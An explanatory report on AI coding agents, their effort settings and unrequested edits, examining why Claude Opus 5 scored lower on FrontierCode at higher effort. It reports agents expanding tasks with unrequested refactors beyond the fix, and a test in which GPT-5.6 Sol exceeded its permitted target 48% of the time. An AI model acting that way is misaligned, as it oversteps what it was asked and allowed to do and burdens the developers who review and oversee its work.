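# Unrequested edits and effort settings in AI coding agents

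## What is a coding agent, and what does its effort setting change?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it decides it is done. Developers give it a request in ordinary language ("the date parser rejects 29 February, please fix it") and get back changed code. Many of these models have an effort setting, with values such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max, that adjusts how much work the model puts into a request.

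Raising a coding agent's effort setting can lead it to change more code than the fix requires. On one task, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, fixed the code at low effort by changing a single character. At xhigh effort, it also rewrote 34 surrounding lines. Opus 5 got its best score on FrontierCode, a benchmark of programming tasks, at medium effort. It is much less clear whether other models behave this way, and on what kinds of work, partly because "effort" is less precise than the name suggests.

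### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, in short pieces of words or code called tokens. It cannot open a file or run a program. The software around the model, called the harness, does both, and it gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is one harness, and other companies have their own.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example of this loop. A user asks for a security audit of a code repository. The harness sends the model the request and a description of its only tool, a command line. The model thinks, writes a command that lists the project's dependencies and checks them for known vulnerabilities, and stops. The harness runs the command and sends back the whole conversation with the command's 2,800 tokens of output added at the end. The model thinks again and writes a command to search the source code for `eval(`,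 a function that executes text as code. The harness runs the search and adds another 1,200 tokens. The model then writes a 6,000-token report and calls no tool, so the loop ends.

To change code, the model writes a tool call that names a file and supplies the new text, and the harness saves it. The model makes an unrequested edit the same way as a requested one, either with an extra tool call or with a longer one.

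The model normally ends the loop by replying without a tool call. A harness can cut a run short, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ends each run with a message that records whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. But the model gets no outside signal when the bug is fixed, so it continues if it treats the task as unfinished.

### Patches and hidden tests

The patch is everything the agent has changed by the time it stops. Programmers usually read a patch as a diff, a listing that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Diffs normally work in whole lines, so a one-character fix appears as one removed line and one added line.

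Many coding benchmarks grade the patch with tests that the agent never sees. They usually follow a method that the benchmark SWE-bench made popular, which starts from a bug that a human developer has already fixed in a real open-source project. The benchmark's makers restore the project to its state just before the fix and give the agent the bug report. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the date parser, one such test would feed in 29 February. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken the handling of other dates. The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the project, runs both sets of tests, and counts the task as resolved only if every test passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that are resolved.

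All of this checks the program's behaviour, not the diff. A patch that changes one character gets the same score as one that also rewrites 34 neighbouring lines, provided the extra changes break nothing that the tests cover. An agent could therefore over-edit on every task in such a benchmark without lowering its score.

### What the effort level does

Hallie (2026), who works on the Claude Code team at Anthropic, describes the mechanism for Claude models in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, with illustrations but no measurements.

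The harness sends the model a request containing the user's message, the harness's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the project's own instruction file, the conversation so far, any open files and the effort level. The model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that hold what it learned in training, are the same at every level. Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level, so the setting works more like an instruction in the prompt than an enforced limit on time or speed. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that the effort setting does go into the prompt itself, ahead of the developer's own content.

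Thinking is only part of what the model practised. Hallie also lists how many files Claude opens, how much it checks, and how many steps of a long task it completes before reporting back to the user. At low effort, Claude would sooner ask for missing context than spend tokens working it out. The effort level also sets how thorough and certain the model must be before it considers the task done, which it judges again on every turn. This threshold may matter most because the model decides when to end the loop. If it must be more certain, it will open another file or run another test when it would otherwise have stopped.

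Higher effort doesn't fix how much work the model does. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan with three hypotheses. If the first check finds the bug, Claude will typically say the other two checks are unnecessary and skip them, although at higher effort it is more likely to run them anyway. In another of Hallie's examples, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. Those tokens can be thinking, tool calls or text for the user, all of which come from the same process and cost the same.

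Raising the effort setting makes Claude more diligent, but diligence doesn't solve every problem. Hallie therefore recommends raising it when Claude skipped a file or never ran the tests, and switching to a more capable model when Claude had all the context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

Hallie's list does not include the size of the patch, but there are some hints elsewhere that effort affects it. According to Anthropic's reference page for the setting, *Effort*, the level affects every token in the response, including the arguments of tool calls. The new code in an edit is such an argument, so the setting directly affects the text of the patch. Anthropic also says that Claude might write more comprehensive code comments at higher levels, and these appear in the diff whether or not anyone wanted them.

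Anthropic's advice on particular models is more directly relevant. It says that Claude Opus 4.7, at lower effort levels, "scopes its work to what was asked rather than doing more than requested." *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes that model's behaviour at low and medium effort in nearly the same terms. These remarks suggest that both models sometimes go beyond the request at higher levels, but this is an inference from guidance about lower effort, and Anthropic gives no numbers.

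Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can "expand the scope of a task" by adding steps that nobody requested or by applying its own judgment about what the task should be. Opus 5 also verifies its work without being prompted, so Anthropic tells developers to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer", which only waste tokens. Anthropic doesn't link the expanded scope to any particular effort level, but it does note that lowering effort on Opus 5 reduces thinking without reliably shortening the visible reply. So one can't assume, without measuring, that a lower setting shrinks everything the model writes, including patches.

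Hallie also says that Claude generally won't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher effort, and that Anthropic watches for "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective. The one-character task is in tension with this claim but doesn't contradict it, since "generally" allows exceptions and 34 lines of code use few tokens compared with a long stretch of thinking. Martin warns more bluntly that too much deliberation can make an answer worse as well as more expensive. But Martin also writes that when effort is too low, Claude may answer from the first search result when it needed the third, or skip a check it would normally run, and in both cases the result looks finished. Anyone who lowers effort to get smaller patches runs that risk.

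### Token limits and task budgets

Effort affects how many tokens a model uses but doesn't cap them. People often confuse it with two other controls that come closer to setting a cap.

One is a hard limit, which Anthropic calls `max_tokens`. It applies to a single request and cuts the response off mid-stream when the model reaches it. OpenAI and Google have equivalents. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the infrastructure enforces the cutoff, and that the cutoff doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return nothing, and the customer still pays for the thinking. Google advises people who want to save money to lower the thinking level and leave the limit alone. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models warns of the same empty but billable response and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at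 first.

The other control is a task budget, which Anthropic offers on most of its recent models. A developer sets the number of tokens for the entire loop, and the model sees a running countdown. In the security audit above, the budget was 100,000 tokens. The first request used 5,000 and left 95,000. The second used 6,800, counting the new tool output but not the resent history, and left 88,200. After the final report, 81,000 remained. The model uses the countdown to prioritize its work and finish cleanly. The budget is advisory and only `max_tokens` is a hard limit, so the model may exceed the budget if stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing it.

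A single request can set effort, a task budget and `max_tokens`. One of Anthropic's samples asks for a refactoring plan at high effort, with a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a `max_tokens` of 128,000. Anthropic says effort controls how thoroughly Claude reasons about each step (depth), while the task budget controls the total work across the loop (breadth). The split is less clean in Hallie's description, where effort also changes how many files the model reads and how many steps it takes. Task budgets aren't available in Claude Code, so effort is the more relevant control for its users.

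### From budgets to levels

On several of these models, named levels replaced a numerical cap on thinking tokens. Developers set that cap with the `budget_tokens` parameter in Anthropic's *extended thinking*, or with the `thinking_budget` that Google Cloud documents for Gemini 2.5 and earlier. Both companies introduced levels in November 2025. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced Google's `thinking_level`, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced its effort parameter. Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject `budget_tokens`, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

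Anthropic's effort level applies to an agent's actions as well as its thinking, whereas the earlier thinking budget limited only thinking tokens. An agent with a small thinking budget could still make any number of edits.

OpenAI and Google define their settings more narrowly. OpenAI's guides the model on how much to think when performing a task, and Google's controls the amount of reasoning. Neither company presents the setting as a control on files read or tests run. It is hard to tell from documentation how much this matters in practice. A model that thinks for longer between tool calls will probably also use tools more, so the three settings may affect an agent similarly despite their different descriptions. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, which performs more model work per answer and operates independently of effort, so a result for one of those models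 "at medium" is incomplete unless it also states the mode.

The levels and API defaults of some current and recent models are as follows.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
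| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no "none" or "minimal" | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low, medium, high | high |

### Why "medium" on one model isn't "medium" on another

One problem is that "high" is the top of the effort scale on Gemini 4 Argon but the middle of the scale on every Claude model in the table.

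Even when two models have the same effort scale, what each level does depends on how the vendor trained that model. Anthropic estimates that Claude Sonnet 5 at medium is about as intelligent as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at high, and that Sonnet 5 at high is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at max. For benchmarking, it advises matching models by the observed length of their thinking rather than by level name. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5.5's levels are "calibrated differently" from Sonnet 5's and tells developers to test every level again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly recommends trying low and medium again before going higher, because GPT-5.5 reasons more efficiently than GPT-5.4.

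Token counts aren't fully comparable between models. Sonnet 5 uses a new method of splitting text into tokens that produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's method for the same text, so identical reasoning from the two models could have different token counts.

Software between the developer and the model can also change the effort level. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests on to many vendors' models. For the Gemini 3 family, the gateway's shared effort setting keeps low as low but changes every other level to high, so a developer who asks for medium gets high. Kiro, a coding tool, runs the GPT-5.6 models at high unless the user changes it, while OpenAI's default is medium, so two people who both report using "GPT-5.6 on default settings" may have run it at different levels.

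Default effort settings have also changed, mostly downward. Anthropic set the default for Opus 4.5 to high in November 2025. The API default was still high for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but Anthropic recommended starting at xhigh for coding and told users in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* to keep the setting there. Anthropic then lowered the recommended starting point to high for Opus 5 and the default to medium for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews defaulted to high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon default to medium.

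Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, still defaults to high effort, although Anthropic now writes that this setting already provides most of the gain in capability and that gains above it are uneven. It suggests xhigh only for the hardest long-running work, and only where the developer has measured a benefit. For Sonnet 5.5, it recommends medium for well-specified coding tasks and high for harder or longer ones. Anthropic gives cost and speed as its reasons for lowering effort, and doesn't present a lower default as a way to get smaller patches.

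These shifts are easy to miss because requests that omit the effort setting use the model's default. A team that omitted it and replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 also went from high to medium effort. If its patches then got smaller, the cause could be the new model or the lower effort level, and the team would have to run both models at several levels to find out which.

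## Which edits are unrequested, and why do they matter if the tests pass?

If a team's patches get smaller after a change of effort level, that is an improvement only if the missing lines were unwanted. The team can't tell this from a line count, because some edits the developer never mentioned still belong in the patch, and an edit can make the patch worse even when every test passes.

### Stated, implied, needed and welcome

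A user who writes "the date parser rejects 29 February, please fix it" explicitly asks for one edit, making the parser accept that date, but also implies others. The parser should still reject 29 February in non-leap years such as 2027, so the new code has to check for leap years. If the parser passes the date to a helper function that also rejects it, the agent has to change the helper too.

A hidden test may check for something the developer didn't request. For example, it might enter 29 February 2027 and pass only if the error contains the exact words "not a leap year". An agent that writes "invalid date" would fail, even though it did what the developer asked. Developers would also welcome some edits they never thought to request, such as a corrected example in the documentation.

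An edit is unrequested if the developer's request neither states nor implies it. An edit is unneeded if someone can remove it without failing a stated check, usually a test suite. Deciding whether an edit is unrequested means judging what the developer meant, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A computer can determine whether an edit is unneeded, but the result holds only for the check it ran. Calling an edit unrequested is not in itself a criticism, because the developer may still welcome it.

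It is difficult to say which edits a request implies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and says Claude should care about people's deeper intentions. Few developers would object, since spelling out every implied edit can take as long as making it. But the agent then has to decide how far to go beyond the stated request.

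Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, distinguish between files that are relevant to a task, files the agent may edit and files it must edit. For example, an agent might have to read the code that receives web requests but leave it unchanged, or update a test that nobody mentioned. The researchers tested an agent based on OpenAI's Codex on 40 maintenance tasks in one company's system of more than 2,900 Java and XML files, and compared its edits with a list of expected ones. The agent missed 62 expected edits and made 56 extra ones. When it also received an automatically generated guide to which files it could, should and shouldn't edit, it missed 34 and made 22 extra ones.

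This was a pilot with one repository and a single run of each task per condition, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, the same agent did both too little and too much, and information about the scope reduced both, so the two problems don't look like opposite ends of one scale.

### When the two definitions disagree

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) test directly whether an edit is needed. They split a patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, remove one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. A block is needed if the tests fail without it.

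Their worked example is also a date parser. According to the bug report, `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". The developer's own fix adds two lines. A hypothetical agent submits four blocks: the fix, a guard that checks the input's type, a renamed local variable and a line that logs a debugging message. The tests fail without the fix but pass without any one of the other three, so only one of the four blocks is needed. Nobody asked for the other three either, so the two definitions agree on every block.

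They don't always agree. All four combinations are possible for the 29 February request:

| | Tests fail without the edit | Tests pass without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The request asks for it or implies it | The leap-year check in the parser | The same correction in a second parser that no test covers |
| The request does neither | An error message worded exactly as a hidden test expects | A renamed variable |

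Test suites have gaps, so they can still pass after someone removes an edit that was part of the job. Goel and colleagues looked for such edits by having a language model write short scripts that call the changed code with extra inputs. They ran each script on the agent's version, on the same version without the edit in question, and on the human developer's version. Of 3,559 blocks of agents' code that looked unneeded, 35% made the program behave as the developer's fix did, so the tests had missed behaviour that the developer also changed. The researchers therefore treat the share of edits that look unneeded as an upper bound on the share that really are unneeded.

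An edit can also be needed to pass the tests even though it was not requested. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes this partly to where benchmark tasks come from. Open-source developers write tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions with maintainers, and the bug report may contain little of what they agreed, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, mention tests that check for an exact error message or function name. An agent can pass such a test only by guessing the message or name, and the guess then counts as a needed edit.

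### Hard cases

A regression test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it guards against the bug coming back. Developers rarely mention regression tests in a one-line request. Benchmarks in the SWE-bench style can't show whether the agent's test is needed, because the grader resets the test files before running them. Whether the test is unrequested depends on the project. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning that a program prints. The task description doesn't mention tests, but an agent that adds one is following instructions, because the prompt includes project guidelines that require contributors to add or edit tests unless an existing one already covers the change.

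In a project without such a rule, the same test would be unrequested, though often welcome. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in patched code, and the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. Such tests add to what a reviewer has to read, but they are useful, so total patch size is a poor measure of over-editing.

Whether a tool's reformatting is unrequested also depends on the project's rules. Under the `LOG_WARNING()` guidelines, contributors should run a command that formats the code in place, so any changes it makes count as requested. But if an agent makes a three-line fix in a long file and then runs a formatter of its own choosing, the diff might show 300 changed lines, 297 of which only move spaces and brackets. Those 297 edits are unrequested and unneeded, and they make the fix hard to find.

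Renaming a variable is usually the clearest case of an unrequested edit, because nobody asked for it and it doesn't change what the program does. But if the fix changes the value of a constant called `FEBRUARY_28` to 29, the old name becomes wrong, and most reviewers would expect the agent to change it.

A defensive guard, which is code that checks for bad input before carrying on, looks harmless, and an agent can easily justify one as caution. Suppose the agent fixes `parse_date("")` and also makes the parser return `None` for any input that isn't text. Before the patch, a program that passed in a number by mistake got an error, and somebody noticed. Now it gets `None` and keeps running, perhaps until it saves a record without a date. The request covered only the empty string, so the wider guard is an unrequested change in behaviour, and it may not cause any test to fail.

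The strongest argument against treating the smallest patch as the best one is that the same bug may also exist in a sibling function. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The new version puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which are unstated correctness conditions that the agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. Cognition's first example is a prompt that identifies a bug in one code path when the same bug exists in a sibling path. The agent has to find and fix both to meet the criterion, so the smallest possible repair to the named path isn't enough.

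This seems right for most bug reports. People report the symptom they saw, usually without checking whether the faulty line was copied elsewhere. If a form rejects 29 February and the spreadsheet importer does too, hardly anyone wants to fix only the form. On this reading, the sibling fix is an implied edit, not an unrequested one, however many lines it adds.

Editing the sibling code may be a mistake, because it may differ on purpose, another team may own it, or the developer may be preparing an emergency release and want as few changes as possible. An agent can also fix the named path and report the other one in its reply, which leaves the decision with the developer. The maintainers who write FrontierCode's criteria know their own projects well enough to rule out most of these problems in advance, but an agent in an unfamiliar repository often can't.

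FrontierCode doesn't reward patches for being large. Lu and colleagues describe an automated scope check for problems such as changes to unrelated files and unnecessary refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Version 2.0 largely keeps the original method. The benchmark also doesn't assume that the human developer's patch is the right size, since that patch can be too small as well as too large. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally accepted, and its reviews often found edge cases in the original patches.

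The sibling case also makes the effect of effort harder to predict. Hallie says Claude opens more files and checks more at higher effort. That should make it more likely to find the second copy of a bug, but it also gives it more code to tidy up. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many of the tasks contain a second copy.

The hardest case is choosing between changing a shared contract, which is behaviour that several parts of a program rely on, and adding a local special case. Suppose a booking form and an invoice form share a date parser, and a developer writes "let people type 'tomorrow' when they book". The agent can add a rule to the booking form or change the parser to accept the word.

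The right patch depends on where the company wants "tomorrow" to work. The local rule looks more disciplined because it affects less, but if the company wants the word to work everywhere, the rule leaves out the invoice form and creates a special case that someone will later have to find and remove. If the company wants it only for bookings, changing the parser means that the invoice form now wrongly accepts "tomorrow" as a payment date. Either patch could be two lines long and pass every existing test, because nobody has written a test for what invoices should do with a word they have never accepted.

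If the project's documentation settles the matter, the agent should follow it, even if that means making the wider change. When nothing in the request or the repository settles it, more tests won't help, because whoever writes them has to make the same decision first. The agent can guess or ask. Asking interrupts the developer and delays the work, which may be worse than a wrong guess in a prototype but much better than one in a billing system. Effort might have an unexpected effect here, since Hallie says Claude is quicker to ask for missing context at low effort.

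### What extra edits cost

The most immediate problem with unrequested edits is that they take time to review. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on human programmers, including a study of code review at Google, which found that larger changes take longer to review and that reviewers prefer small, focused ones. An agent's patch doesn't mark which lines are extra. To review the one-character fix that Claude Opus 5 made at xhigh effort, someone would have to compare all 34 rewritten lines with the old ones before concluding that only one character mattered.

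Reviewers can't safely skip the extra code just because the tests passed. When Goel and colleagues removed unneeded blocks of code and ran their scripts, the program's behaviour changed in 89% of cases, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to the ones in the tests. The 35% that matched the developer's fix suggest that some of those changes are improvements, but reviewers can't identify which ones from a passing test suite.

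Unrequested edits can also cause problems later. Projects keep a history of every change, and when a new bug appears, developers often search that history for the change that caused it and undo it. If one patch contains a fix, a rename and a refactor, and the refactor turns out to be faulty, undoing the patch also brings back the original bug. To keep the fix, someone has to separate the parts by hand. Tangled changes also distort data about defects, according to research that Goel and colleagues cite. Anyone who counts the files touched by bug fixes, for instance, will count a file that the agent only tidied as one that had a bug.

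Maintainers also care about how easy the code will be to change in the future. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical to what the maintainer wanted. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. FrontierCode treats this split as a reason to fail the patch. The split is not an unrequested edit, so a maintainer can object to a patch even if it passes its tests and stays within scope.

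### How often maintainers reject patches that pass

The best-known measurement of this gap is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a patch that a contributor asks a project to accept, and merging it into main adds it to the official version of the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked.

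The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted it or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave a main reason for each rejection. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

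Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests.

Reviewers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't properly fix the problem. "Breaks other code" meant it touched unrelated code and caused a failure there. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Newer models tended to fail for less serious reasons. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, for instance, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

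None of these categories covers only unrequested edits. A reviewer could record a needless refactor as poor quality, or as breaking other code if it did damage, and might not record it at all after finding a functional bug. METR also deleted stray debugging files by hand before the review, so the maintainers didn't see that kind of unrequested edit, and told them to ignore missing tests. The study is therefore good evidence that code can pass tests without being mergeable, but weak evidence about how much of that difference comes from over-editing.

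The rejection rate also has limits. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve repositories and one harness. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

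### Edits and actions

An agent can also exceed a request without changing the patch. It might delete a file that version control doesn't track, empty a database table or send a message to a customer. A reviewer can reject an unrequested edit before anyone runs the code, but these actions take effect as soon as the harness runs the command, and the diff may not show them. Deleting a tracked file counts as an edit, because the deletion appears in the diff and the developer can restore the file.

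A model's record of staying within its permissions is a poor guide to whether it will make unrequested edits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that passes this test every time could still rename variables unasked in a file it is allowed to edit.

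## Why did Claude Opus 5 score lower on FrontierCode at higher effort?

Unlike benchmarks that only run tests, FrontierCode limits how much of the codebase a patch may touch, so a model can lose points by doing more than the task needs. Anthropic and one of FrontierCode's developers both say this is why Claude Opus 5 scored lower at effort settings above high. This probably explains at least part of the drop, but neither gives a count of scope failures at each effort level, so the size of that part is unclear.

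### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Each FrontierCode task gives the agent a copy of an open-source project, a short description of what to change, and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Examples in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a document of test results that accompanies the model, include fixing websocket bugs in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and extending a set of rules that check JSON schemas. The agent works alone until it submits a patch.

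The tasks come from 36 projects, whose maintainers wrote them and decided what an acceptable patch looks like. Lu and colleagues group the criteria along six axes:

| Axis | What the patch has to do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Solve the problem | Runs hidden tests, which a language model first adapts to the agent's code if the task is open-ended |
| Regression safety | Leave existing features working | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
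| Mechanical cleanliness | Pass the project's build, formatting and style checks | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Include tests that capture the new behaviour | Runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Touch only what it needs to | Checks files, size and sometimes the location of the changes |
| Code quality | Follow the project's conventions and stay readable | Has a language model review the diff against written instructions |

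The task's author marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is anything that would make a maintainer reject the patch in review. Many blockers are correctness tests, but they can also be performance requirements or limits on scope. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted share of the available points, some of which depend on style and readability.

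Suppose a task's criteria are worth ten points. A patch that passes every blocker but loses two points for readability scores 80%. If the same patch also exceeds a blocking limit on size, it scores 0%. So a 34-line rewrite like the one Opus 5 added to its one-character fix could lower a model's score slightly or reduce it to zero, depending on whether the maintainer classified the size limit as a blocker.

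The scope check can combine three kinds of limit. File limits specify which files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. Size limits cap the number of changed lines or files, or the net growth of the code. For semantic limits, a language model judges whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as a single function.

Each kind of limit would catch a different version of the 34-line rewrite. A limit on which files can change won't catch it if all 34 lines are in the file that contains the bug. A cap on net growth won't catch it if the agent replaces 34 old lines with 34 new ones. A cap of 20 changed lines would catch it, and so would a rule that confines edits to one function, if the rewrite spills into the next one. A rewrite inside the right function and under a generous line limit might lose no points for scope, though it could still lose some for code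 quality.

These limits matter more on FrontierCode than they would on a benchmark with large patches, because when the right answer is a few lines long, even a modest refactor can be larger than the fix. Lu and colleagues made the tasks difficult by adding quality criteria instead of requiring more code. FrontierCode's patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, yet the tasks are harder for agents.

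A limit can also be too tight and reject good work. To catch this, each author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, and writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0% and 100%. These checks are unusually careful for a benchmark, but people wrote the trial solutions, which may not closely resemble the patches a model produces at max effort.

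Cognition runs each model five times at every available effort level and averages the results for each level. The headline figure is the model's highest average. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker.

### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

The original version of FrontierCode, from June 2026, had 150 tasks. Cognition calls the full set Extended, the hardest 100 tasks Main, and the hardest 50 Diamond.

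Version 1.1 also has 150 tasks and reports results for Main and Extended. It treats some internet use as cheating. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may look things up, but a run scores zero if the graders flag it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Scores from FrontierCode 1.0 and 1.1 aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 got 34.3% on Main in version 1.0 and 46.5% in version 1.1, and its Extended score rose from 51.8% to 59.6%. All of Opus 5's published scores by effort level come from version 1.1.

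Version 2.0 followed in October 2026 with larger and more varied tasks. Cognition drew them from 55% more repositories and added categories such as security patches and performance optimisations. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, so a patch can score zero for more reasons. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0.

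### Opus 5's scores

Cognition ran and scored Opus 5 at all five effort levels, and Anthropic published the results in the system card. Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort on both sets of tasks, with 53.4% on Main and 63.6% on Extended. Anthropic charts the scores for the other four levels but doesn't print their values. It notes that the score declines above high effort, meaning at xhigh and max.

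The system card's summary table could mislead a quick reader. According to its caption, Opus 5's results come from max effort unless otherwise noted. The FrontierCode row lists 53.4% without a note, but the section on FrontierCode shows that this score comes from medium effort.

At their best effort levels, Fable 5 scored 53.5% on Main, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%. Opus 5 at medium effort was therefore almost level with Fable 5, Anthropic's larger and more expensive model. Opus 5 doesn't do badly on this benchmark, but it is puzzling that additional work at xhigh made its patches worse by the maintainers' standards.

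### How a score can fall while the fixes improve

Extra work can lower the score even if it makes the model better at solving the problem. Here is an invented example. At medium effort, a model fixes the problem correctly on 60% of tasks, and 5% of those correct patches break a blocking scope limit. At max effort, it fixes 66% of tasks correctly, but 18% of the correct patches break the limit. If every other patch that passes gets full marks, the scores are:

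- medium: 60% × 95% = 57%
- max: 66% × 82% = about 54%

At max effort, Claude Opus 5 solves more problems but scores three points lower on FrontierCode. If the benchmark only ran tests, the model's score would have risen by six points.

In this example, the higher level stops raising the score once about 14% of the correct patches break the limit, because 66% × 86% is roughly 57%. If the model had broken the limit on only 10% of its correct patches at max, twice the rate at medium, the score would have risen to about 59%. So a rising score at higher effort doesn't show that a model is editing with restraint, because it may be over-editing more often while solving enough extra tasks to make up for it.

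The drop also depends on scope limits being blockers. If a violation removed only a tenth of a patch's points, the model would score about 60% at medium effort and 65% at max. FrontierCode mixes blocking and non-blocking criteria, so the real effect of a scope violation lies between these cases. Predicting it would require knowing how many of the 100 Main tasks have a blocking scope limit and how tight those limits are.

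### The evidence that scope is the cause

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, Cheng-Yuan Lee of Cognition, one of FrontierCode's developers, said the lower score was expected because the benchmark grades both whether the code is correct and whether the model makes only the necessary changes. At higher effort, Opus 5 tends to refactor the surrounding code even when a small fix would do, and the graders count the refactoring as an error.

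Lee illustrated this on X by comparing the one-character fix from low effort with the xhigh patch that also refactored 34 lines around it. Both patches work and differ only in how much they edit. But Lee picked this one task to make a point, and a model that over-edited on 3% of tasks could produce as striking an example as one that over-edited on 30%. The example also compares low with xhigh, whereas the score peaked at medium.

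The Decoder placed Lee's explanation next to charts from two other benchmarks, Frontier-Bench and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, where Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh. Despite the similar name, Frontier-Bench is unrelated to FrontierCode. Lee's explanation relies on FrontierCode's scope criteria, so it doesn't automatically explain the lower scores on the other two benchmarks.

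Anthropic's system card attributes Opus 5's lower FrontierCode score at higher effort to the model making more changes than the task requires, such as refactoring or other edits meant to improve the codebase. Anthropic tested this explanation by adding a brief instruction to the prompt that told the model to stay within the scope of the task. The instruction "recovered performance on most of these tasks". The published scores come from runs without it.

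If adding only an instruction about scope recovers the lost points, over-editing is a natural explanation for the loss, because such an instruction would do little to help an agent that had run out of time or misunderstood the bug. This is the main reason to believe that the over-editing explanation is at least partly right.

The experiment leaves some room for doubt, though, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the wording of the instruction or the resulting score. "Most of these tasks" could mean six out of ten or sixty out of seventy. If Anthropic reran only the tasks that Opus 5 had failed at higher effort, some would have passed by luck, since models often pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Rerunning the same tasks without the instruction and comparing the results could rule this out. It would also help to know whether the instruction made Opus 5 fail any tasks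 it had been passing, perhaps by discouraging edits they needed.

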